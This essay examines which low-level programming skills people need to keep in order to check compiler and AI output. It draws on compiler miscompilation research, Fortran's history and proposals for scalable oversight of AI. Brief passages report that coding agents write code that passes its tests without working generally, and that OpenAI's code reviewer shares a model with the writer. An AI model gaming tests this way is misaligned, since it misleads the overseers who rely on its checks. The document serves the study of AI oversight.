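# Which lower-level human skills must survive for AI outputs to stay checkable

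## What does it take to check something a machine has produced?

Programmers usually write in a language people can read, and other software translates it into instructions a processor can run. Software that handles lower-level details so that people can work in simpler terms is called an abstraction layer. These layers have accumulated since COBOL and FORTRAN appeared in the late 1950s, and they have made the skills below them rare. AI systems that write code, mathematical proofs and research may be the next layer, or they may be different enough that the term is misleading. Either way, people who use their output need a way to tell when it is wrong. The older layers provide a long record of how people did this after most of them had stopped examining the levels below.

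### One small program, read at two levels

Source code is the program as people write it. A processor can directly run only machine code, which is instructions stored as numbers. *Machine-level program representation*, a university lecture (Hovemeyer, 2023), lists the ways to run a program written in source code. A compiler translates the program into machine code. An interpreter reads the source and carries out the steps itself. The Java virtual machine mixes these strategies and is an example of a managed runtime, a system that runs a program and handles memory and other low-level work for it. Libraries add another layer. They contain ready-made code, for tasks such as sorting a list or opening a network connection, that a programmer calls without reading.

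The textbook chapter Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly* has a conveniently tiny example in the language C, a function that takes a whole number and returns that number plus two:

```c
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

A common compiler, gcc, turned it into seven instructions. The middle column below shows them in assembly language, a readable form of machine code with one line per instruction.

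| Machine code | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `55` | `push %rbp` | Saves a value that belongs to the calling code |
| `48 89 e5` | `mov %rsp,%rbp` | Marks out a working area in memory |
| `89 7d fc` | `mov %edi,-0x4(%rbp)` | Stores the input, `a`, in memory |
| `8b 45 fc` | `mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax` | Loads `a` into a register, a small store inside the processor |
| `83 c0 02` | `add $0x2,%eax` | Adds 2 |
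| `5d` | `pop %rbp` | Restores the saved value |
| `c3` | `retq` | Returns to the calling code, leaving the result in the register |

Someone who reads the C can verify at a glance that the function should return its input plus two. If the job called for three, they would see the mistake. But they can't verify that the processor will add two, because they rely on the compiler for that. They also can't tell what happens when `a` is already the largest number that fits, since the C standard leaves that case undefined. Someone who reads the assembly can see that the fifth line adds 2, and can tell that an oversized sum wraps round to a negative number on this processor. But the seven lines don't show what the number stands for or whether the 2 was intended.

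Translation discards information, and a good compiler discards a lot. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) presents four odd C functions for adding two numbers, including one with a loop and one that calls itself. The compiler reduced all four to the same single add instruction. Someone who saw only that instruction could not tell which function it came from.

The loss is usually harmless, but Microsoft engineers found an exception in early 2002 during a security review of Windows. The code read a password, used it, and then overwrote it in memory with zeros so nobody could recover it later. Howard (2002), in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, told a security mailing list that the source looked fine, but the overwriting step was missing from the assembly. The compiler's optimiser, which makes programs faster, had deleted the step as wasted work because nothing read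 that memory afterwards. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, uses almost the same program as its teaching example.

The compiler had followed the rules of the language, which did not require it to keep the step that erased the secret. Reading the machine code alone would not have been enough either. CIRCL's *CWE 733*, a copy of the catalogue entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, notes that only the source reveals whether the programmer meant to clear the memory. To see the fault, someone had to know what the program was meant to do and also read the machine code. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) named the general problem *WYSINWYX*, short for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute", and pointed out that it can defeat any analysis of source code, including mathematical proof.

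### Producing, recognising, diagnosing

It takes different skills to write `adder2`, to notice that somebody's version of it is wrong, and to work out whether a wrong answer came from the source, a library, the compiler or the processor. In practice, a person can have some of these skills without the others, so they may be able to check a program they could not have written.

Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes moments to check once finished but much longer to solve. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) also includes cases where checking takes as much work as producing the answer, or more. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Wei adds that preparation can shift the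 balance, since anyone given an answer key, or a set of tests that covers enough cases, can quickly check a competition problem or a piece of code. Somebody still needs the skill to write the key or the tests, but the people who use them do not.

There is little point in asking whether people can check something until someone has specified the kind of error to look for. A layperson can see that the pictures load on a website like Instagram, but could use Microsoft's password program for years without noticing the missing erasure, because everything visible to a user was correct. Wei therefore seems too generous in suggesting that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram is working properly. Verification capacity here means the ability of particular people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check.

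Diagnosis probably depends more on the ability to produce. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites studies suggesting that good debuggers are usually good programmers, though the reverse does not always hold. This is a correlation, and weak evidence about experts. But experts also have trouble, even when a machine gives them the diagnosis. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) describes an AI reviewer that comments on every proposed code change in OpenAI's internal repositories. Several times Trębacz thought a comment on familiar code was wrong, and realized it was right only after an hour of investigation. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade such comments found the job very hard when the code was not their own.

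Checking a reported fault in a program is easier than confirming that the program has no faults of a particular kind. A comment that alleges a fault at a particular line gives the reader somewhere to start, but to confirm that there are none, a person has to rule out every place where one could be.

People who rely on an abstraction sometimes still have to diagnose problems in the layer beneath it. Programmer Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) argues that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, meaning that details they were meant to hide come through anyway. Abstractions therefore "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". For example, TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data reliably, runs on top of a protocol that may lose or reorder data. TCP resends the missing pieces, but that doesn't help if the cable is cut.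 Similarly, database languages let people state what they want and leave the steps to the database, yet some queries run thousands of times slower than others that mean exactly the same thing. To fix a slow query, the programmer has to study the steps.

Spolsky argues from experience, without measurements, and most of the leaks in the essay are noticeable because something slows down, crashes or fails to compile. The missing password erasure had no such symptoms. Ordinary work gives programmers plenty of practice at tracing slow queries but almost none at noticing faults without symptoms, so we should not expect everyday leaks to maintain that skill.

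### One person, one team, a whole profession

Very few people still need assembly language, mainly for device drivers and some obscure parts of operating systems (Loukides, 2024, *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*). Early compilers had enough bugs that assembly served as the "court of last resort" when a program misbehaved. Today, Loukides writes, a puzzled programmer is more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have hit a compiler error. If that is right, Spolsky's advice to learn the underlying layers has a limit. A working programmer may need to understand one or two layers down, but can usually ignore the rest.

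Relying on "usually" is safe only because someone else is checking. Compiler Explorer, a website that Godbolt founded, shows compiler output next to the source, and the archive of Godbolt's blog, *Archive — Coding*, puts its traffic at 92 million compilations a year. That figure counts compilations, not careful readers, but it suggests that people still use the skill. The password case shows how a few careful readers can help everyone else. Once Howard had posted the finding, any C programmer could guard against the problem without knowing how to read assembly.

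Programmers can rely on someone else to check a program only if that person is still able to inspect it and has a reason to do so. They must also understand the person's report well enough to act on it. If an expert could have found a fault but nobody asked them to look, the program has not been checked.

Most individual programmers lost the ability to check machine code or never had it, but the profession as a whole kept it. Whether a company or team has the ability depends on its staff, and recent proposals for overseeing AI tend to focus on this middle level. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to question AI developers, with no AI help available, about work the developers have accepted. They ask that some responsible human understand each key aspect, not that one person understand everything. *Keeping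 an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise splits the work, so that system developers might watch technical functions while subject experts judge the outputs.

Dividing the work is sensible and probably unavoidable, but a team can then hold all the relevant knowledge and still miss a fault that is visible only to someone who knows two pieces of it. If one Microsoft engineer had known only the purpose of the password code and another had seen only the compiled instructions, neither would have found anything wrong.

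### Read it, compare it, or trust less of it

People check a layer in three broad ways, and they ask for different skills.

The most direct way to check a layer's output is to read it. This is how the engineers at Microsoft found the missing erasure, and it can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. It is also slow, so although seven instructions are easy to read, nobody reads a whole browser this way. Loukides points out that modern processors reorder instructions and start on some before it is clear whether they will be needed, which makes following a program at the machine level much more difficult than it was in the 1960s and 1970s.

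Another way is to compare the output with an independent result. A programmer can compile the same source with two compilers, run both programs on the same inputs and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the machine code would not work because, as Dive into Systems warns, the instructions vary with the compiler's version and the operating system. Comparing answers takes no knowledge of assembly until they differ, and then somebody has to find out which is wrong. Comparison finds only errors that the two sides do not share and that show up in whatever the tester compares. If both compilers delete the password erasure, for example, the programs will produce identical answers, and Howard described that optimisation as common in most modern C and C++ compilers.

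The last is to shrink the part that people have to take on trust. Engineers call this the trusted computing base, which consists of the parts of a system that must be correct for a check on the rest to be valid. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. For someone who checks `adder2` by reading the C, the base includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Someone who reads the assembly can remove the compiler from the list, but has to add the tool that printed the listing.

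A more ambitious version is to prove the compiler correct. The C compiler CompCert comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a proof assistant (software for verifying formal proofs), that the code it generates matches the source. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined where errors could still get in. These places include the proof's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's language, which could be inaccurate, and some of the ways CompCert calls on outside algorithms. Fewer people have to read machine code, but somebody has to judge whether the formal description of C is accurate. A proof also covers only the properties in its statement, so if that statement covers only a program's visible behaviour, leaving a password in memory doesn't violate it.

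### When machines help with the checking

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not evaluate well unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote an early definition about making good use of limited human attention, and a later one about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Trębacz describes the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The methods use AI to help with the judging, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides before a person. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), they amplify a signal that comes from human judgment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme that stacks automated evaluators but still has to ground them in human judgment. The human judge is therefore part of the trusted computing base,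 the set of components that the system's security depends on. Even if machines check machines, somebody must at some point be able to tell whether the checking is any good, and which of the older skills that takes is an open question.

Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of code could overwhelm human reviewers well before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to follow. Automated review helps with volume, but it is a weaker form of comparison than a second compiler. Trębacz acknowledges that OpenAI's code-writing and code-reviewing systems are parts of the same model, which raises the chance that bad code slips past the reviewer. Some developers there have also begun to treat the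 reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release.

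## When compilers and managed runtimes arrived, who could still read the layer beneath?

Before 1954, almost everyone who programmed a computer worked in machine code or assembly language. Programmers could read every instruction in their own programs, but other people usually could not. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the first Fortran compiler, recalled in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976) that existing programs were too unreadable for anyone to adapt to a similar problem. He had programmed some earlier machines, including one that read its data from loops of paper tape. During a long calculation on that machine, an error appeared and disappeared at regular intervals, and for a long time nobody could explain it. Eventually somebody inspected the tape and found a half twist in the glued loop, which made the machine read each number backwards on every second pass.

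The compiler changed which parts of a program people could read and how many people could read them, but there had been no golden age of checking before it.

### What the assembly programmers objected to

Backus called the programmers of the time a "priesthood". They welcomed simple aids that took away drudgery but mocked any plan to open programming to outsiders, and some even opposed decimal numbers.

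Their technical objection was speed, and it was reasonable. Existing "automatic programming" systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) explains that customers put up with this because early computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the kind that handles fractions and very large numbers. Programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines that did this arithmetic, so clumsy code elsewhere hardly mattered. IBM's new 704 did the arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster, so clumsy code elsewhere now slowed programs noticeably. Backus's team believed that customers might reject Fortran if its compiled programs ran only half as fast as handwritten code.

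When the team described its plans to prospective customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most of them did not believe that a compiler could produce efficient programs. Backus's account does not suggest that they worried about losing the ability to check the programs. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, a much later retelling, Haldar adds an objection about control, asking how programmers could trust instructions they had not written. That is closer to a worry about verification, but Haldar presents it as a general sentiment without attributing it to anyone.

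In its preliminary report of 1954, the Fortran team predicted that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and included no special provision for locating errors in formulas. Instead, the team suggested that someone could check a program by working backwards from it to a specification of the problem, without the author's help. This check is sensible and requires no knowledge of the machine, but it can't catch errors introduced by the compiler.

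### More than half the instructions in eighteen months

IBM sent the Fortran compiler to customers in April 1957. One group at Westinghouse received an unlabelled deck of punched cards, suspected that it was the compiler, and got it working entirely by guesswork. Their test program printed 28 pages of correct results with a few formatting errors.

Other sites adopted Fortran nearly as quickly. Backus (1957), in *Present Status of FORTRAN*, summarised reports from 35 sites that summer. Twelve lacked the necessary equipment or had unsuitable problems, and 35% of the other 23 already used Fortran for at least half of their programs. An April 1958 survey of 26 sites found that over half used it for more than half of their problems, and many used it for 80% or more.

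By that autumn, some sixty sites had 704s. Backus (1958) wrote in *Automatic Programming* that over half of the instructions for these machines "are thought to be" Fortran's output. This was an estimate by the product's own maker, but Haldar retells it as a survey finding about all code running on IBM computers. The figures are also a poor guide to the hardest work. In 1957 sites still wrote a few very large programs by hand, such as nuclear reactor calculations, and these took up most of the available machine time.

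Backus thought that customers adopted Fortran mainly for economic reasons. Programmers cost at least as much as the computer they used, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Ryckman reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that Fortran cut programming effort at General Motors by a factor of 5 to 10 and accounted for 40% of the computer's load within eight months. It also let engineers outside the group of 15 to 20 full-time programmers write their own programs, in a notation that Ryckman considered easier to read and change than assembly. More people could now check a program against the problem it was meant to solve, though a smaller share of them could check the machine's instructions against the program.

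### Reading the output for sport

For a while, programmers still read the compiler's output. Ryckman remembered that it was "great sport" to scan it and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". The early compiler made many translation errors, and its error messages were not much help. A missing parenthesis, for example, produced an error about a "nonzero level reduction".

Compiler output was hard to follow from the beginning. Backus described jumps that corresponded to no statement in the source, and loop statements that produced no instructions in one program and many scattered ones in another. The results often astonished the people who had built the compiler. They could still explain the results, but only by dividing up the work, with one colleague understanding the rearranged formulas, others the indexing, and others the use of registers.

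IBM sent every site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick and known as "the Tome", so customers could investigate faults themselves. The Software Preservation Group's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* also mentions somebody using a microfilm copy of a listing to debug a hardware problem. Most customers took the easier option of contacting IBM by telegram, letter or telephone. A coordinator passed each fault to whoever had written that part of the compiler, and IBM then sent correction cards to every site. Customers had to notice that something was wrong, but about a dozen people could diagnose the faults for everyone.

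Relying on so few people was risky. Sheldon Best, who wrote one of the most intricate parts of the compiler, returned to MIT before the team had finished debugging it. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus says that two colleagues "studied and studied and diagrammed" Best's work before completing the job. Asked how long that took, he said only that it took no longer than the debugging as a whole, which was "quite long". The two colleagues recovered the missing understanding, but they were very capable, they had the full text of the program, and IBM was willing to pay them while they learned.

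### Memory, arithmetic and secrets

The next layers replaced different skills. Dennis Ritchie developed C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and Unix soon showed that people could write most of an operating system in C instead of assembly, the usual choice until then. C programmers stopped choosing instructions and registers, and most of them could no longer check the compiler's choices. But they still had to manage memory by hand, requesting blocks of it, tracking them with pointers (values that record where something is stored) and releasing each block at the right time.

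Managed runtimes also took over the job of releasing memory. A garbage collector finds memory that a program can no longer reach and frees it for reuse. Lisp had one by about 1960, and Java made them common in the 1990s. Most programmers then stopped working out when it was safe to release a block of memory. They lost that skill, but they also needed it much less, because a program that leaves the job to the collector can't release memory too early.

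Other properties became harder to check. Many garbage collectors move data and may leave an old copy behind until something overwrites it. Microsoft's engineers found that a password erasure was missing by reading the compiler's output, but with such a collector, even an erasure that runs may miss a copy. Many virtual machines also compile the busiest parts of a program as it runs, based on what has happened so far in that run. Two runs of the same program can therefore produce different machine code, so there may be no single listing to read.

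Shared libraries hid a different kind of knowledge. Fortran II, which IBM released in 1958, let programmers compile a subroutine separately and combine it with other people's work. *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026), an essay on a personal website, argues that shared scientific libraries such as IMSL and NAG depended entirely on separate compilation. That is probably too strong, since Backus mentions small subroutine libraries in the early 1950s, but separate compilation did make routines much easier to share.

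Scientists who use a numerical library no longer need to practise numerical analysis, which includes the study of how small rounding errors grow during a calculation. They can still do some checking, such as putting the library's solution back into a set of equations to see whether both sides nearly match. But for some sets of equations, a badly wrong answer also nearly matches, and recognising them takes some of the numerical analysis that the library was supposed to make unnecessary.

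Cryptographic libraries are harder to check. A programmer can confirm that a message comes back intact after encryption and decryption, but an insecure library will pass the same test. To check security, somebody has to understand both the mathematics and the machine, because even the time an operation takes can reveal information about a secret key.

### How rare did the skill become?

The available measures are indirect. Of the 31,771 people who answered a question about programming languages in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 6.9% wanted to work in assembly over the next year, compared with 39.3% for Python and 1.3% for Fortran. Of those who had recently used assembly, 45.3% wanted to continue. These assembly figures measure interest in using the language, not the share of programmers who use it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) lists JavaScript, SQL, HTML/CSS,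 Python and Bash/Shell as the most used technologies, and none of these normally requires people to manage memory by hand.

University teaching has changed too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish model curricula for computer science. A version of the 2001 architecture section, Swarthmore College's *AR. Architecture (33 core hours)*, which may be a draft, gives 9 of its 33 hours to assembly-level organisation. The 2013 version, ACM's *AR*, has 16 hours, all in the second tier of the core, and 6 of them cover assembly-level organisation. A 2022 draft, also headed ACM's *AR*, kept both numbers. Departments can do more than these curricula recommend. UT Austin, for example, requires all computer science majors to take *C S 429 Computer Organization and Architecture*, a fairly low-level course.

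Surveys of preferences and lists of teaching hours don't show how many people could find a fault. Students may spend nine hours on assembly and still overlook a wrong instruction in `adder2`, while someone who never took a course might spot it. A proper test would give programmers source code and a compiled version with a planted discrepancy, and count how many found it.

Shares can also mislead, because the profession has grown so much. If each of the sixty or so sites with a 704 had as many full-time programmers as General Motors, they had roughly 900 to 1,200 in total. The 6.9% who wanted to work in assembly in 2025 were about 2,200 people in a single survey. Wanting to use assembly doesn't mean someone can read it well, and General Motors may not have been typical. Still, it seems quite possible that more people can read machine code today than in 1957, even though they are a much smaller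 share of the profession.

### Who kept the skill, and who paid

By the mid-1960s, employers were already asking how much of this skill they needed. Haldar cites a 1965 management briefing in which the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still produce better code than a COBOL compiler. Honeywell then asked how many such programmers were available, or even needed, at an average site.

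Video is one of the fields that still need people who can read and write assembly. The developers of FFmpeg, free software for encoding and decoding audio and video, write its most heavily used parts in assembly by hand. Most of this code uses instructions that operate on many values at once. One of them adds sixteen pairs of bytes in a single step, which suits video because a picture is a long row of similar numbers. The developers say that handwritten assembly often makes such code ten or more times faster. In tests on dav1d, a video decoder, code that the compiler automatically converted to use these instructions ran about 2 times faster, while handwritten versions could reach 8 times.

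Some programmers prefer intrinsics to assembly. These are functions that look like C but correspond closely to particular instructions. FFmpeg's developers, who enjoy writing assembly, put intrinsics at around 10–15% slower than handwritten code, and admit that supporters of intrinsics would disagree. The project tells contributors in its documentation not to use them, since they need "a good optimizing compiler which gcc is not". On the project's mailing list, one developer defended assembly as something to write once and forget. Urpala (2008), in *A little something on MMX/SSE intrinsics*, replied that code tuned for one kind of processor may be far from ideal on a slightly different one. If Urpala was right, the project needs a continuing supply of people who can revise its assembly.

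In December 2024 the FFmpeg project set up a public course to train assembly programmers. FFmpeg (2024) aims for people who finish the lessons to be able to contribute to its software. Learners need to know C, especially pointers, and high-school mathematics. Hackaday's *Learn Assembly The FFmpeg Way* (2025) recommended the course as a more interesting way to learn than the usual tutorials, and by April 2025 the lessons had 5,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the first lesson, high-school students have written assembly for FFmpeg. So the skill may be easier to learn than its rarity suggests, at least when someone teaches it.

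However, the course teaches a narrow version of it. The lessons use a thin abstraction layer that gives registers simpler names, and they give general-purpose registers only a supporting role. The details of those registers matter more in operating systems and in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source. Someone who can write a fast routine for pixels may not be able to tell whether a compiler has mistranslated a password program. FFmpeg's developers test assembly as well as read it. FFmpeg's list of tasks for beginners includes adding tests to checkasm, a tool that runs assembly routines against plain C versions and compares the results.

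Other employers pay for other parts of the skill. Processor makers and large software companies fund compiler teams because a new chip is of little use without a good compiler. Security firms and governments employ malware analysts, who have to read machine code because malware rarely comes with its source. Makers of small embedded devices sometimes need assembly where memory is scarce or timing is strict. For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect extra checks on any machine code that developers can't trace back to the source. Developers of cryptographic code use assembly for speed and to stop a compiler from introducing timing differences that could reveal a secret.

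Only a few of these niches exist by design. Aviation regulators require people to look beneath the source code, and universities require students to learn about the layer below it. FFmpeg's course is also deliberate, but its purpose is faster video, and any ability to check compilers is a side effect. If compilers produced code as good as that of FFmpeg's best programmers, the main reason for the course would disappear, even if people who could read compiler output were still needed.

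Demand for software doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay people to check it. Much of the web depended on the cryptographic library OpenSSL in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. The flaw had been in released versions for about two years, although anyone could have read the source code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and large technology companies began to fund more developers only after the disclosure.

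## How do compilers produce wrong code, and who finds out?

Anyone who read OpenSSL's source closely enough could have found Heartbleed, because the mistake was in the source. But a compiler can also introduce a mistake into a program whose source is correct. In a miscompilation, the compiler accepts a correct program and silently translates it into machine code that does something else. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give an example from the version of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux:

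```c
int foo (void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so it should return 0 (false), but the compiled version returned 1. A likely explanation is that the compiler treated an unsigned byte as signed, so it read the eight bits for 255 as −1. The bug was in Ubuntu's modified copy of GCC, so a reviewer could not have found it in these lines or in the official GCC source.

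*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) defines correct translation more exactly. For a source program P and an input x, let P(x) be the set of results that the language allows, and let T(x) be the set of results that the translated program can produce. The translation is correct for x if T(x) ⊆ P(x), which means that every result the machine code can produce is one the language allows. The translation of `foo` was incorrect because the machine code produced only 1, when the language allowed only 0.

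Many miscompilations come from optimisers. Yang and colleagues describe a typical optimisation as an analysis of the program, a check that a change would be safe, and the change itself. The most common root cause they found was a faulty safety check. For example, LLVM, the framework behind the Clang and Rust compilers, could shorten the test "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b", where a and b are constants. This is valid if a is smaller than b. But one version compared a and b as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned number is more than four billion. LLVM treated 0 as smaller than −3, so it shortened "x equals 0, or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3". The compiled test gave the wrong answer whenever x was 0.

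In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su liken miscompilations to hardware faults. One compiler bug can put errors into many programs, and the bug may affect only a code path that rarely runs. Programmers suspect the compiler last because it is usually right.

### Random programs and a majority vote

People normally test a compiler with programs whose correct output they know, but these tend to cover cases the testers have already thought of. Yang and colleagues spent three years feeding compilers random C programs from a generator called Csmith, without knowing what any of the programs should print. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. This method, called differential testing, involves giving the same input to several independent implementations and investigating any disagreement. If two compilers disagree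 about a valid program, at least one of them is wrong, and with three or more, a majority vote suggests which.

Valid test programs are hard to generate because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed number, after which a program may do anything. It lists another 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between several outcomes. If a test program includes any of these, two correct compilers can disagree, so a disagreement doesn't show that either has a bug. Csmith has about 40,000 lines of code, and most of its complexity comes from avoiding these cases. It analyses each program while building it, discards unsafe fragments, and wraps arithmetic in extra checks. The finished program prints a single number computed from the final values of its global variables, which the tester compares across compilers.

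Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others. These included several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, and even the verified compiler CompCert, though only in parts that its proof did not cover. The commercial compilers each failed within a few hours. LLVM accounted for 202 of the bugs and GCC for 79, and GCC's developers gave 25 of theirs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Some 23 of the bugs appeared even with optimisation disabled, a common precaution among programmers who distrust an optimiser. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, wrote in the blog post *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that the total had reached 344 by the time the paper was ready for publication.

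Standard test suites had missed these bugs even though they ran much of the compilers' code. GCC's own tests ran about 75% of its lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that by less than half a percentage point. A line that works in one test can still fail in combination with other code.

This kind of testing required people who knew the C standard in unusual detail. They also had to shrink each failing program, partly by hand, because compiler developers rightly ignore reports with thousands of lines of random code. A useful report contains a few lines that the compiler has obviously got wrong. The compiler's developers then diagnosed the bugs. LLVM's team often fixed a bug within hours and usually within a week. The researchers estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

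Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't reveal an error that every compiler shares. But they never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and they suggest this is because compilers have such different internal representations of a program.

### Deleting code that never runs

In 2014 Le and colleagues published a method for testing a compiler without a second one to compare it with. They run a program on a chosen input and record which statements never execute. Then they delete some of those statements at random and compile the program again. The new version should behave exactly as the old one did on the same input. If it doesn't, the compiler has made a mistake.

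Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I, whatever they do on other inputs. Testing a compiler with such programs works because the compiler has to produce code that is right for every input. It can't ignore statements that don't run on the inputs in I, so deleting them changes its analysis and leads it to optimise the rest differently.

One of their examples started from GCC's own test suite. The original program passed ten values to a function that stopped the program if any value was wrong. All ten were right, so the stop commands never ran, and every compiler handled the program correctly. The researchers' tool, Orion, then deleted several of the stop commands, which made the function short enough for Clang to copy into the place that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted. According to LLVM's developers, the first had probably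 combined the steps that filled in a three-byte record into a single four-byte operation. The second treated that operation as undefined because it ran past the end of the record, and left out instructions the program needed. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning when I got to the root cause".

In eleven months, Le and colleagues used Orion, a tool with about 1,500 lines of code, to file 195 reports against GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, and some had been in released compilers for years. UC Davis' *emi project* page later listed a total of 1,602 bugs, of which developers had fixed 1,007.

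### How much of this reaches ordinary software?

Marcozzi and colleagues tested whether compiler bugs found with random programs matter, a question they had often heard. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed, and compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system, about 10 million lines of code, with and without each fix. Testers using random programs had found 27 of the bugs, users compiling real software had found 10, and researchers formally verifying LLVM's optimisations with a tool called Alive had found 8. The percentages below are shares of all package builds for each group of bugs.

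| How people found the bugs | Build reached the faulty compiler code | Bug may have triggered | Machine code changed | Test failures in packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing (27 bugs) | 70% | 28% | 6% | 1 |
| Use on real software (10 bugs) | 65% | 19% | 2% | 1 |
| Formal verification (8 bugs) | 43% | 13% | 7% | 0 |

The researchers then repeated the exercise on SQLite, a database whose tests cover more than 98% of its statements. They found one more failure, but it occurred because the compiler had mistranslated the test code, not the database. They also read a sample of the changed machine code by hand. Some changes did not affect what the program did, and others could cause harm only in very specific circumstances. For one bug, they read all 52 affected functions and concluded that none could fail.

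This is good evidence that bugs in a mature compiler rarely harm ordinary programs. Bugs that users had reported affected other people's software no more often than bugs found by random testing, which suggests that random testing finds more than curiosities. But the study excluded effects on security and looked for harm mainly by running test suites, which would not have caught the missing password erasure.

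Someone who deliberately looks for a harmful case is more likely to find one. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies zkVMs, systems that issue a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The proof covers only the compiled program, so if the compiler introduces an error, the proof can be valid even though the answer is wrong. For each of 124 known LLVM bugs, an AI agent tried to write a Rust program that the bug would break. It succeeded for 60 of them, though this doesn't show that typical Rust programs trigger these bugs.

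### Agents that write the tests

Csmith's creators had to encode their knowledge of the C standard by hand. AI agents can now supply much of that knowledge. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) uses language models to extract features from old GCC and LLVM bug reports and combine them into new test programs. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer describes asking an agent to test NVIDIA's compiler for graphics chips and leaving it to run in a loop while they slept. The agent worked out for itself which instructions to test and which combinations were free of undefined behaviour. The engineer expected it to find bugs, but not so many so quickly. The same approach found bugs in LLVM's compiler for AMD chips at about the same rate.

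Google has gone furthest in combining the steps. Its XLA compiler translates machine-learning programs to run on the company's own chips, called TPUs. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, and a full run executes them well over a million times across different machines and simulators, yet silent errors still get through. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents that read the compiler's source and write tests for particular parts of it. Other agents check whether each discrepancy is a real bug or an invalid test, write a small fix, and look for faults in the fix. Together with more conventional tests, this work has led to fixes for over 142 bugs, and another 103 are under review.

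In one bug that the agents found and fixed, a program wrote a value to position 5 of a list of 300, but the compiled version also overwrote position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions with an 8-bit counter, which starts again after 256 values, so positions 5 and 261 had the same number.

Human maintainers still approve every change. Cano and colleagues report that a short fix with a failing test lets an expert confirm within seconds that a bug is real. Confirming that the fix is right can take more knowledge. The agents rarely got local details such as array bounds wrong. They failed mainly where the code depended on an unwritten assumption about another part of the compiler, or about the chip, that only a maintainer knew. Cano and colleagues want maintainers to turn these assumptions into automated checks. That would preserve what the maintainers know now, but someone would still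 have to notice new assumptions as the compiler changes.

Researchers also relied on maintainers' judgement to measure how well agents repair LLVM. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), published in March, active LLVM developers reviewed every patch the agents produced and judged that no combination of model and agent truly resolved more than 21% of the bugs. In July, *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested available techniques on 423 real LLVM problems and also found them limited. Newer models have probably surpassed both results, and by November Google's agents were already producing fixes that maintainers accepted. But the case for expert review doesn't depend on the exact percentage. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes the compiler, the tests and the repairs, and warns that coding agents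 are known to produce code that passes its tests but doesn't work more generally.

### From symptom to instruction

Testers look for compiler bugs, but most other people encounter one as a fault in their own software and have no reason to suspect the compiler.

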